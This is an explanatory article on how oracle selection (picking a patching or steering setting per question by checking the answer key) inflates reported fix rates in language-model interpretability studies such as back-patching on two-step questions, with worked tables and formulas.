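# Choosing the layer or strength of an intervention example by example, by checking whether the answer became correct

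## What does it mean to choose an intervention by checking the answer?

Some studies of language models try to correct wrong answers by editing the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, while leaving the question and the trained weights unchanged. Such an edit can be made in many places and at many strengths, so the researchers try a list of edits on each question and count the question as fixed if any of them produces the correct answer. Oracle selection means choosing the edit for each question in this way, by comparing its output with the correct answer. The share of errors it fixes is an upper bound for any method that applies one edit from the same list to each question without using the answer key.

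### Layers, hidden states and edits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, which the layer updates using the states of other tokens and any facts stored in its own weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses notation equivalent to h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at token position i and layer ℓ, so i and ℓ together specify where an edit takes place. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examines models with between 32 and 80 layers, so there are hundreds of places to intervene on even a short question.

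Patching overwrites a hidden state with another one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard form, in which the replacement comes from an earlier run of the model on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter saves a hidden state from the first run and inserts it at the same layer and position during the second. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context.

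Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They record a token's hidden state at a late layer, then rerun the prompt with that state inserted at an earlier layer, at the same token position. The idea came from questions that need two steps. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. They found the first step mostly in the early layers and the second in later ones. They suspected that the model sometimes finishes the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. Back-patching gives the late state another pass through layers that may hold that fact.

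Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, whereas patching replaces the state. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) write the new state as h + α·v, where v is the chosen vector and α its strength. The vector is often the average difference between hidden states for responses that show a desired behaviour and responses that show its opposite. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), a study of models that fail to correct false claims, reports that one steering method had too little effect below a strength of 5 and degraded the text above 20, with the best compromise at 10. The correction rate peaked when steering was applied at layer 11. Other tasks show no such best strength. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering often changed more outcomes, but it improved some and worsened others.

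A setting is one complete choice of how to intervene (the layer or pair of layers, the token position and, for steering, the strength). A grid is the set of all settings that a study tries on each example. One reason to try more than one setting is that the best layer for steering varies by input. Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer for each input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best single layer across all inputs in a 32-layer model, and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer model.

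### What a repair study tries to show

Repair studies usually aim to explain why a model fails. Biran and colleagues studied only errors on questions where the model answered each step correctly on its own but failed when the steps were combined, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. If an edit using only the model's own hidden state then produces the right answer, that is some evidence that the model had the information it needed but failed to combine it in time.

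A second, practical aim is to make models err less, which requires counting the correct answers an intervention breaks as well as the errors it fixes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested several kinds of intervention on 400 clinical vignettes in which a model had to spot medical hazards. One of them corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, a fix rate of 20%, but disrupted 25 of 47 correct detections. Its break rate, the share of initially correct examples that the intervention makes wrong, was therefore 53%. The fix rate alone would have made the intervention look modestly successful.

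"Fixed" also has to mean that the model reached the right answer, not just that it abandoned the wrong one. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that choose between answering, calling a tool, asking for clarification and declining. They looked at cases where Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering stopped the tool call in 59.8% of these cases but led to the correct action in only 43.7%. In the rest of the cases where steering stopped the tool call, the model made a different mistake.

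### Four rates from one table

The results of a repair study fit in a table with a row for each initially wrong example and a column for each setting. The entry Y(x, a) is 1 if setting a gives the correct answer on example x, and 0 otherwise. With n examples and k settings, there are four natural ways to turn the table into a single number.

- The oracle fix rate is (1/n) Σₓ maxₐ Y(x, a). It takes the best entry in each row and then averages over the rows.
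- The best fixed-setting fix rate is maxₐ (1/n) Σₓ Y(x, a). It averages each column and then takes the best column, so one setting has to serve for every example.
- The random-setting rate is (1/nk) Σₓ Σₐ Y(x, a), the average of all the entries. The share of settings that correct one given example is that example's success density, and the random-setting rate is the mean success density.
- A selector's rate is (1/n) Σₓ Y(x, s(x)), where the selector s is a rule that picks a setting for x from information available before the answer is known.

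Suppose a model has failed four questions and the grid has three settings. Setting A fixes question 1, B fixes questions 2 and 3, and C fixes question 3. No setting fixes question 4.

| Question | A | B | C | Any setting | Success density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 33% |

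The oracle fix rate is 75%, because three of the four rows contain a 1. The best fixed setting is B, at 50%. A setting drawn at random works 33% of the time. A selector that sends question 1 to A and the others to B reaches 75%, while one that sends question 1 to B and the others to A fixes nothing.

That the oracle rate comes out highest is a matter of arithmetic. Whatever setting a selector picks for an example, the resulting entry is somewhere in that example's row, and no entry exceeds the largest one in its row. Averaging over the rows keeps the inequality, so no selector can beat the oracle. A fixed setting is just a selector that ignores the question, and a random draw gives the row's average, which cannot exceed its maximum either. The random-setting rate is also the average of the column averages, so it cannot exceed the best column:

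random-setting rate ≤ best fixed-setting fix rate ≤ oracle fix rate.

The oracle rate equals the best fixed rate only if a single setting fixes every example that any setting fixes. Otherwise, the difference is the share of examples that another setting fixes but the best fixed setting does not. In the toy table, question 1 is the only such example, so the difference is 25 percentage points. The oracle rate would be at least as high as the best fixed rate even if the table were filled by coin flips, so a higher oracle rate is not by itself a sign that the edits suit the examples.

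Other fields have worked with these quantities for years. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) surveys the problem of picking the best program for each instance of a hard computational task. In that field, the imaginary perfect selector is called the "oracle selector" or virtual best solver, and its counterpart is the single best solver. (That literature mostly minimises running time or some other quantity, so the oracle is a lower bound.) The gap between the two can be very large. In a demonstration from *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015), the best of five simple classifiers was right 53.5% of the time and the others about half the time, yet at least one of the five was right for 99.5% of the test cases. The task had only two classes, so whenever two classifiers disagreed, one of them had to be right.

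The closest formal match comes from routing, the problem of deciding which of several language models should answer a query. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, define the same zero-or-one variable with models in place of settings, and they insert two further steps between the best fixed choice and the oracle:

best fixed choice ≤ best selector tested ≤ best possible selector ≤ oracle.

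The first inequality requires the tested selectors to include those that always make the same choice. The best possible selector is defined relative to a stated signal, such as the prompt's topic or length. It is no better than a fixed choice if the same model has the highest chance of success for every value of the signal. It equals the oracle only if the signal always identifies a model that succeeds whenever any model does. In principle, the full text of the question could be such a signal, since with deterministic outputs it determines every entry in the question's row of the table. But writing down that perfect rule would require the completed table, which was made using the answer key.

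Biran and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token, so a repeated run gives the same entry. With sampled outputs, each entry is one draw from a range of possible answers, which gives the oracle a further advantage. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each succeed on a query with probability 0.1. If the ten draws are independent, an oracle that checks all the answers succeeds 65% of the time, because that is the probability that at least one is correct. A selector that has to choose a model before seeing the draws would succeed only 10% of the time, even if it knew every success probability exactly.

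### Where the answer key enters

Using correct answers to choose a setting is ordinary practice and is sound in its usual form. Researchers try the grid on a validation set of questions, keep the setting that does best, and measure its fix rate on a separate test set. Li and Li, for example, fixed the steering vectors and strengths for their final evaluations before they opened the test data. The test answers are then used only to mark the results, so the fix rate estimates what the same setting would do on new questions of the same kind. Oracle selection instead chooses the setting for each question by using the answer to that same question.

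The best fixed-setting rate in the toy table falls between the two. It applies one setting throughout, but B was chosen and scored on the same four questions, so this rate is somewhat inflated too. The best of several noisy averages tends to lie above the true value of the best setting. Shihab and colleagues prove that, as a result, choosing the best fixed option on the test data makes the gap to the oracle look smaller, on average, than it is.

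The content of the edit can also depend on the correct answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the patched state comes from a prompt whose answer is "Paris", so it is no surprise that the model outputs "Paris". In part of their procedure, Gadgil and colleagues use an "oracle steering vector", which they compute by subtracting the hidden state for the undesired response from the hidden state for the desired one. Earlier attempts to correct answers to two-step questions also supplied part of the solution. Biran and colleagues describe one that injected a representation of the intermediate entity (John Lennon, in the example) into the computation, so the experimenter had to know that entity beforehand.

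In back-patching, every number in the edit comes from the model's own run on the same question, which is a real strength of the method. But choosing among the edits by checking the answer brings in information from the answer key. Suppose the grid for a yes-or-no question has two settings, one that always pushes the model to "yes" and one that always pushes it to "no". Neither edit contains any information about the question, yet oracle selection over the two has a fix rate of 100%, because the answer key is used to pick which edit counts each time.

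### Two readings of one number

Biran and colleagues report that back-patching yields the correct answer for between 32% and 66% of initially wrong questions, depending on the model and the token. By definition, this figure is the share of errors for which at least one setting in the grid gives the correct answer. The method can be said to correct that share of errors only if someone could find the right setting for a new question without an answer key.

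*Hopping Too Late* has wording that fits each sense. Its conclusion describes back-patching as significantly improving performance on questions the model had got wrong, which most readers would take in the second sense. Its limitations section is more careful, describing the procedure as "not a practical inference method" because only some back-patches give the correct answer.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested an intervention on 46 two-step questions and counted a question as correct if any pair of source and target layers led to the answer. Accuracy was 50%, against 19.57% for plain prompting and 35.71% when they asked the model to think step by step. They rightly present the intervention as a proof of concept, but its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of the two baselines, which had only one attempt per question.

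The same confusion arises in work on routing. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) notes that people easily mistake the gap between a router and the oracle for "headroom" that better routing could capture. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses an oracle to pick how many sampled answers to put to a vote for each problem, and calls the resulting score "an upper bound, not a method". Conversely, Shihab and colleagues caution that if the tested selectors gain nothing, this shows only that those selectors failed, and a better one might still exist.

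In the toy table, the first reading gives 75%. The second gives 33% for someone who picks blindly, 50% for someone who has learned from other questions to use B, and more only with a selector that can tell question 1 from the rest. Gadgil and colleagues trained a selector of this general kind, which predicts the steering layer from the prompt. The first reading needs no selector, but its value as evidence about the model depends on the size of the grid and on how often an arbitrary edit would have produced the right answer anyway.

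## How was the back-patching result on two-step questions obtained?

Biran and colleagues report figures of 32.44% to 66.33% for back-patching. These are oracle fix rates, so they depend on which questions the researchers tested and how many pairs of layers they tried for each.

### The questions

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as an entity, a relation and a second entity. Two facts form a chain when the second starts with the entity that ends the first, as with (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Hand-written templates turn each chain into a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The prompt never names John Lennon, whom the authors call the bridge entity. They picked bridge entities with many Wikidata entries, which favours well-known ones, and produced 82,020 questions.

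A model can answer such a question without taking two steps. It might say Yoko Ono because she is a famous spouse, or because her name often appears near the word "Imagine". To catch both shortcuts, the authors gave each model two shortened prompts: "The spouse of the performer is", without the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is", without the word that links song and singer. If the model answered Yoko Ono to either, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 13% to 14% of the questions for the four models from Meta's LLaMA family. The filter also makes it less likely that an edit repaired the answer merely by erasing "Imagine", since the model did not name Yoko Ono when the word was missing.

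The authors drew two groups of questions for each model from those that remained. In the first group, the model answers both the question and its first step correctly. In the second, it gets the question wrong although it can answer both steps separately. The fix rates come from the second group. The authors took at most 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, which left between 202 and 595 per model. This sample may therefore have a different mix of entity types from all the failures among the 82,020 questions.

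### Why the authors moved states backwards

To find out where each step takes place, the authors used the decoding method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt designed to elicit a description of an entity. The description indicates what the state encodes. When the state came from the token "Imagine", the LLaMA models' descriptions named the bridge entity in 42% to 64% of cases, mostly with states from early layers. When it came from the final token, "is", the descriptions included the correct final answer for 71% to 87% of the questions the models had answered correctly and 33% to 50% of those they had failed, mostly with states from later layers.

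This order suggested that a model fails when it identifies John Lennon too late. The layer averages only partly support this. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered incorrectly and at layer 8.9 when it answered correctly. In LLaMA 3 70B, the averages were 29.2 and 27.1. The two LLaMA 2 models showed almost no difference, and in the 13B model the entity became readable slightly earlier for incorrect answers (7.4) than for correct ones (7.7).

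The decoding experiment already used a generous success rule. For each source layer, the authors inserted the state at every target layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted the layer as a success if any continuation named the entity. This is a reasonable way to test whether a state contains a piece of information, since most ways of reading it out may fail for unrelated reasons. The repair experiment applies a similar rule to a model's answers, which readers are used to seeing scored on one attempt per question.

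### One back-patch, and how many there are

In a 32-layer model, for example, the experimenter could copy the state of the token "Imagine" from layer 15 to layer 5. They run the prompt once and record the state at layer 15, then run the same prompt again with the recorded state in place of the one at layer 5. Tokens before "Imagine" are unaffected, because a token's state depends only on itself and the tokens before it. The recorded state can affect the final token, "is", from layer 6 onwards. If that state encodes John Lennon, the name becomes available ten layers sooner.

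The patched state also passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time. A patch from source layer ℓₛ to target layer ℓₜ adds ℓₛ − ℓₜ layers of processing at that position without adding weights. The experiment was run twice, once patching the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and once the last token of the prompt ("is").

The target layer is always lower than the source layer, so a model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 possible pairs. That makes 496 pairs for 32 layers, 780 for 40 and 3,160 for 80. Biran and colleagues do not say outright that they tried every pair, but they counted a question as corrected if one of the source-target pairs gave the answer. They also report that patches into high target layers of "Imagine" never succeeded, so they must have tried those layers.

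A full sweep would have taken a lot of compute but was possible. For the 595 failures of LLaMA 3 70B, it would require about 1.9 million generations at each token position. According to the paper, every experiment finished within 24 hours on one to four GPUs, which would require at least 22 generations a second. That rate is plausible for prompts this short, processed in large batches. If some layer pairs were skipped, the grids were smaller than these counts.

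### The fix rates

The first version of the paper, which Biran and colleagues posted in June 2024, covers the four LLaMA models.

| Model | Layers | Possible pairs | Failed questions | Fix rate at "Imagine" | Fix rate at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41.02% | 42.45% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32.44% | 36.07% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 38.81% | 47.16% |
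| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57.31% | 57.81% |

The October 2024 revision added models from Pythia, another openly released family, and the top of the range rose from 57.81% to 66.33%. The number of failed questions per model also varies more in that version, and the smallest sample has 202.

All four LLaMA models have a higher fix rate at the last token of the prompt. The authors suggest that failures may arise mainly in the stages that take place there. The evidence for this is thin in LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B, where the difference is only 5 and 3 questions, respectively. The difference is 31 questions for LLaMA 3 8B and 15 for LLaMA 2 13B.

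Comparing models is also difficult because they get different numbers of attempts. LLaMA 3 70B has the highest fix rate in the table, but it also has more than six times as many possible pairs as the 32-layer models, and extra attempts can only raise an oracle rate. Grid size does not explain everything, since LLaMA 2 13B has the second-largest grid and the lowest rates. Separating the effect of grid size from other differences between the models would require giving each model the same number of attempts.

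Each figure also covers only one token position. Counting a question as corrected if a patch at either position worked would double the grid and give a rate at least as high as the larger of the two figures. For LLaMA 2 13B, the rate would be between 36.07%, if patching at one position corrected no questions that the other missed, and 68.51%, if no question was corrected at both.

### The 100% for correct answers

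Biran and colleagues ran the same experiment on questions that the models had answered correctly from the start, and report 100% for every LLaMA model at both token positions. They describe back-patching as correcting a large share of failures "while keeping the correct cases at 100%". The success rule is the same as before, so a question counts toward the 100% if at least one pair of layers leaves the right answer in place, even if patches between other layers change it.

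With hundreds of pairs to choose from, this is almost guaranteed. Some patches change very little. A patch from one layer to the layer just below it repeats a single layer of processing. When a patch goes into a high layer at "Imagine", the model has probably already passed most of the relevant information from that word to "is". The authors similarly explain that patches into high layers don't correct any answers because the model has too little computation left to complete the two steps. Such late patches will often leave right answers intact for the same reason.

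If each of the 388 questions that LLaMA 2 7B initially answered correctly stayed correct under only one of the 496 possible patches, the reported figure would still be 100%, even though a patch chosen at random would break a correct answer 99.8% of the time. The real break rates are surely far lower, but the 100% figure doesn't measure them. Someone with the answer key could also preserve every correct answer by leaving those questions unpatched.

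Measuring harm would require the break rate of a fixed pair a, which is the fraction of initially correct questions that the model gets wrong when a is used. For m initially correct questions, this is (1/m) Σₓ (1 − Y(x, a)), where Y(x, a) is again 1 for a correct answer. The published 100% does not show that the break rate is zero.

### What the heat maps count

The paper also has heat maps that show where successful patches occur, with source layers on one axis and target layers on the other. According to the caption for LLaMA 2 13B, the percentages are shares of all successful back-patches, so a cell showing 1% means that one in a hundred successful patches used that pair of layers, not that the pair worked 1% of the time.

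A pair's fix rate has a different denominator, the number of failed questions. Suppose one pair corrects 41 of the 413 failures, a fix rate of about 10%. Its cell would show 1% if all pairs together produced 4,100 successful patches, and 5% if they produced 820. Converting a cell into a fix rate requires this total, which the caption does not give.

The maps also give questions unequal weight. Each question adds one success for every pair that can correct it, so the bright areas mainly reflect the questions that are easiest to correct. The maps still show which regions of the network are involved. At "Imagine", successes are more common when the source is a lower layer, where the model tends to identify John Lennon. At "is", they are more common when the source layer is high and the target layer is low, so that the last token passes through most of the network again. Biran and colleagues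 read both patterns as consistent with their account of the two steps.

For the same reason, the fix rate of the best fixed setting is unknown. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" corrected 134 questions, a fix rate of 32.44%. That rate would be the same whether a single pair corrected all 134 or each question needed a different pair, so the best fixed pair could correct anywhere from one question to 134. The lower extreme is unlikely because the successes cluster in certain regions, but a more exact figure would require the results for each pair.

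### The earlier correction experiment in *Patchscopes*

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used the any-pair rule to correct answers to two-step questions, in a smaller experiment with a different kind of patch. One of their questions is "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They took the state of the last token, which should encode that the company is Microsoft, and inserted it at the word just before "the company". In effect, the model then had to complete "The current CEO of Microsoft".

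Unlike back-patching, this method moves a state to a different token, so the experimenter has to know where the description of the company begins. The authors acknowledge that they relied on knowing how they had built the questions. Back-patching the last token of a prompt doesn't require this knowledge, which Biran and colleagues rightly count as an advantage.

A question counted as a success if patching from any source layer to any target layer, whether higher, lower or the same, made the correct answer appear somewhere in the next 20 generated tokens. The model was Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It has 40 layers, so each question had 1,600 possible patches.

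The authors generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which the model could complete both steps separately. Unlike the failed group in the back-patching study, these 46 include questions the model already answered correctly, so the reported 50% is an accuracy over all 46 and cannot be compared directly with the fix rates in the table above. With patching, the model answered 23 questions correctly, against 9 (19.57%) with plain prompting. Patching therefore corrected between 14 and 23 of the 37 initial failures, depending on how many of the 9 stayed correct, for an oracle fix rate of 38% to 62%.

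The comparison with step-by-step prompting is weaker than it looks, even apart from the 1,600 attempts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" before the question but still allowed the model only 20 tokens, which leaves little room to write out steps. The reported accuracy of 35.71% also does not match a whole number of questions out of 46. It would fit 15 out of 42, for instance, so this baseline may have been scored on a slightly different set. They also suggested that a system could learn where to patch.

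### How the result is worded, then and later

Biran and colleagues word the claim in their abstract carefully. They write that for a given share of failures "there exists a back-patch" that leads to the correct answer, and they kept this wording in the version published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. In the introduction, they say that the failures have "the potential" to be corrected if one chooses the optimal layers. In the results section, they leave the choice of layers to future work.

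The conclusion omits the condition. In the first version, the heading above the experiment also omits it, stating that back-patching improves performance on two-step questions. According to the limitations section, back-patching could become practical if someone found an efficient way to select the layers beforehand, but step-by-step prompting would be far more effective for anyone who only wants the best accuracy.

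Later papers tend to repeat the shorter claim. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, cite both of the studies described here and write that patching states from later layers into earlier ones "improves multi-hop performance". They do not mention that the experimenters picked the layers by checking the answer. This weakens their argument only slightly, because they cite the result as evidence for an account of how models chain facts, and then dispute that account and offer a rival explanation. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that back-patched features "can improve performance on challenging queries". The word "can" makes this literally true, but readers can't tell that the improvement depends on the answer key. The omission matters more here because the paper proposes a way to make models reason better, and its readers will naturally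 take back-patching as an earlier method with the same purpose.

Back-patching can be evaluated without the any-pair rule. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies the technique to models that process both images and text, and compares accuracy gains separately for each pair of source and target layers. Each pair is applied to all questions, and any correct answers it turns wrong reduce its gain. To control for the extra computation, the study also applies the same patches to text versions of the tasks. In most combinations of model, task and number of patched layers, image patching gained more than the control for a majority of layer pairs. This comparison does not show the size of the difference.

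Other researchers have tried to do without an answer key. *Back Attention* (2025) trains a mechanism that gives lower layers access to states from higher ones. *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to decide which hidden states to patch while the model is answering. On MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions, this classifier-based method raised the share of correct answers from 18.45% to 23.63%, while step-by-step prompting reached 27.44%.

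## How does the fix rate grow with the number of settings tried?

Trying more settings can raise an oracle fix rate but never lower it. How fast the rate rises depends on how often a single setting works, how similar the settings are and how much the questions differ in difficulty. Biran and colleagues report a fix rate of 41% for LLaMA 2 7B, with up to 496 attempts per question. That rate could come from very effective edits or from edits that almost never work.

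### Independent attempts

Suppose that each setting corrects each question with the same probability p, and that the outcomes are independent. A question stays wrong only if all k settings fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected oracle fix rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

While kp is small, each extra setting adds almost p to the fix rate, but the gains shrink as the rate approaches 100%. Reaching a rate R takes k = ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p) settings.

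With 496 settings, an edit with a success probability p of about 0.11% per attempt, or roughly one in 940, would appear to fix 41% of errors under oracle selection. LLaMA 3 70B has 3,160 possible pairs of layers, so a p of only 0.027% would be enough to produce its higher rate of 57%. With p = 0.3, thirteen settings already give a rate of 99%, so using hundreds or thousands adds almost nothing.

None of these values is an estimate of how often back-patching works. With an oracle rate of 41% over 496 settings, a randomly chosen setting could correct anywhere from 0.083% to 41% of questions on average. The rate is 0.083% if each corrected question has exactly one working setting, and 41% if every setting works on all of the corrected questions.

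### Similar settings and unequal questions

A single layer usually changes a state only a little, so copying a state from layer 15 to layer 5 and copying it from layer 16 to layer 5 are hardly separate attempts. If the 496 settings formed 62 groups of eight, and the settings in each group always succeeded or failed together, the grid would amount to 62 attempts. A fix rate of 41% would then require a p of 0.85%, eight times as high as before.

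Differences between questions also flatten the curve. If half the questions have p = 0.6 and the other half cannot be fixed, the average is still 0.3, but the fix rate cannot exceed 50% however many settings are tried. The table below shows a smoother case, in which p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, so many questions have p near 0 and some have p near 1.

| Attempts | p = 0.3 for every question | p varies, with average 0.3 |
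|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 13 | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% |
| 496 | 100% | 88% |

In the right-hand column, reaching a rate of 99% would take about two million attempts. The easy questions are solved within the first few, and nearly all later attempts go to questions on which they rarely work. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that when success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α is the distribution's first parameter (0.3 here). They also prove that if the average success rate is p, repeated attempts can solve at most a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of the questions. This is because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so variation in the success rate between questions raises the expected share of failures.

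The proof assumes interchangeable attempts, like repeated samples from one model, but a grid is a fixed list of settings that can complement each other. In the toy table in the first section, the random-setting rate is 33%, so the formula gives 70% for three settings. The oracle rate is higher, at 75%, because A and B fix different questions. The formula is therefore not a strict upper bound for a grid, although a grid of mostly neighbouring layers will usually fall well below it.

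If a study reports both the oracle rate R and the random-setting rate p, then ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p) is the number of independent attempts at rate p that would produce R. If this number is far below the number of settings tried, the fix rate grew more slowly than it would with independent attempts, because the settings tend to fix the same questions, some questions are easier to fix than others, or both.

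### The same curve for sampled answers

Researchers who let a model answer the same question many times use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it from a larger set of samples, which also works for settings. If a grid has K settings and c of them correct a given example, the chance that a random choice of k settings includes at least one that works is

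1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. (The fraction is zero when fewer than k settings fail.) Averaging over the examples gives a curve that starts at the random-setting rate for k = 1 and ends at the oracle rate for k = K. For the toy table it runs through 33%, 58% and 75%.

Like an oracle fix rate, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even if no one could pick out the correct one. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it, using sampling records released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to almost every problem in 10,000 samples, but the most common answer was correct only 87% of the time. In another set of records, for a 1-billion-parameter model on harder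 maths problems, the figures were 88% and 45% with 256 samples. The gap can also widen. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes a sampling method that makes correct answers more likely overall but boosts the leading wrong answer by more.

Intervention studies have an advantage over repeated sampling because the same setting can be tried on every question. Layer 17 is always the same layer, whereas the numbering of samples is arbitrary, so the seventh sample is no more likely to be correct than any other. A grid may therefore contain one setting that works far more often than the average, and researchers can find it on some questions and use it on others.

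### A study in which almost every question has a working patch

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a very large search of this kind on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. They gave each problem twice to LLaMA 3.1 8B and to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. One prompt asked for a step-by-step solution (a chain of thought), and the other for only the final number. They saved the hidden states of every token in the written solution. They then inserted one hidden state at a time into the direct-answer run, at the layer it came from and always at the last token of the prompt, and let the model generate up to 400 tokens.

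| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy, written-out solution | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success per patch, early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Success per patch, middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Success per patch, late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |

The 99.5% figure covers all problems, including those the direct prompt already got right. Only six problems had no working patch, so the oracle fix rate for the direct prompt's errors is also at least 99.5%.

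Patching covered about half the layers, so a problem has up to N × ⌈L/2⌉ patches, where N is the number of tokens in the written solution and L is the number of layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the model's GSM8K solutions average 172 tokens, according to a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). A solution of that length allows up to about 2,750 patches. If each patch independently had a 25% chance of fixing the answer, 19 patches would give a 99.5% chance of at least one fix.

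The follow-up extends the experiment to 25 tasks and reports results for a single layer. The values in the last column below are approximate because they come from applying the check described earlier to the follow-up's rounded percentages. The deduction and tracking tasks are the seven-object versions.

| Model and task | Patches per question | Success per patch | At least one success | Equivalent independent attempts |
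|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 172 | 26% | 97% | 12 |
| LLaMA, logical deduction | 293 | 11% | 84% | 16 |
| LLaMA, geometric shapes | 341 | 4% | 84% | 45 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 246 | 30% | 98% | 11 |
| Qwen, tracking shuffled objects | 379 | 7% | 80% | 22 |

If attempts were independent and questions equally hard, all five rates would round to 100%. The actual rates rise much more slowly. On GSM8K, trying sixteen layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B instead of one raises the rate only from 97% to 99.5%.

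Mehrafarin and colleagues also plot the share of problems solved against the number of patches tried. They start with the location (a relative position in the written solution, plus a layer) that solves the most problems, then keep adding the one that solves the most of those remaining, rather than choosing patches at random. The curve therefore starts at the best fixed setting. With the two longest generation limits, the best single location in the first quarter of the solution solves 71% and 80% of problems, while the best one in any later quarter solves at most 24%. When the limit is below 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter solve the most problems, but only after a search over at least 50 locations.

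The 80% is more impressive than the 99.5% because it uses the same location for every problem. That location was chosen and scored on the same problems, which inflates the result a little, but with over a thousand problems the bias should be small compared with the rise from 8.7%. The 80% is still below the 84.6% that the model reaches when it writes out its solution, and the patched state comes from such a solution.

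### Patches that make the model write out its working

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single hidden states often contain enough information to solve the problem. A patch could also help because a state from a step-by-step run overrides the direct prompt's instruction not to show steps, and the model then solves the problem in the usual way.

The authors sorted the text that LLaMA 3.1 8B generated after each patch into seven types, which makes it possible to look into this.

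| Output after the patch | Success per patch | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% | 99.0% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% | 97.0% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% | 94.2% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% | 92.7% |
| Noise, such as symbols or repeated tokens | 3.0% | 29.2% |
| Text without an answer, or nothing | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying each output type's frequency by its success rate suggests that roughly four fifths of the successful patches produced some written working. When the model gave only a final answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 8.7% without any patch. Yet 92.7% of problems have at least one successful patch of this type. Final answers alone make up a third to a half of all outputs, or around a thousand attempts per problem, so even a low success rate leaves few problems unsolved. The effect is clearest for noise, where only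 3% of patches succeed but 29.2% of problems have at least one success. The scoring method contributes to this, since it counts the last number in the output as the answer.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show that an edit that uses no information about the particular problem can have much the same effect. They selected a reasoning-related feature of the model's internal states, chose a layer and strength using training and validation data, and boosted the feature once, at the first step of generation. Applying the same edit to every GSM8K problem raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy under a direct prompt from 24.5% to 73.3%. A prompt that asked for reasoning gave 79.3%. With the edit, the average output grew from 17 tokens to 83.

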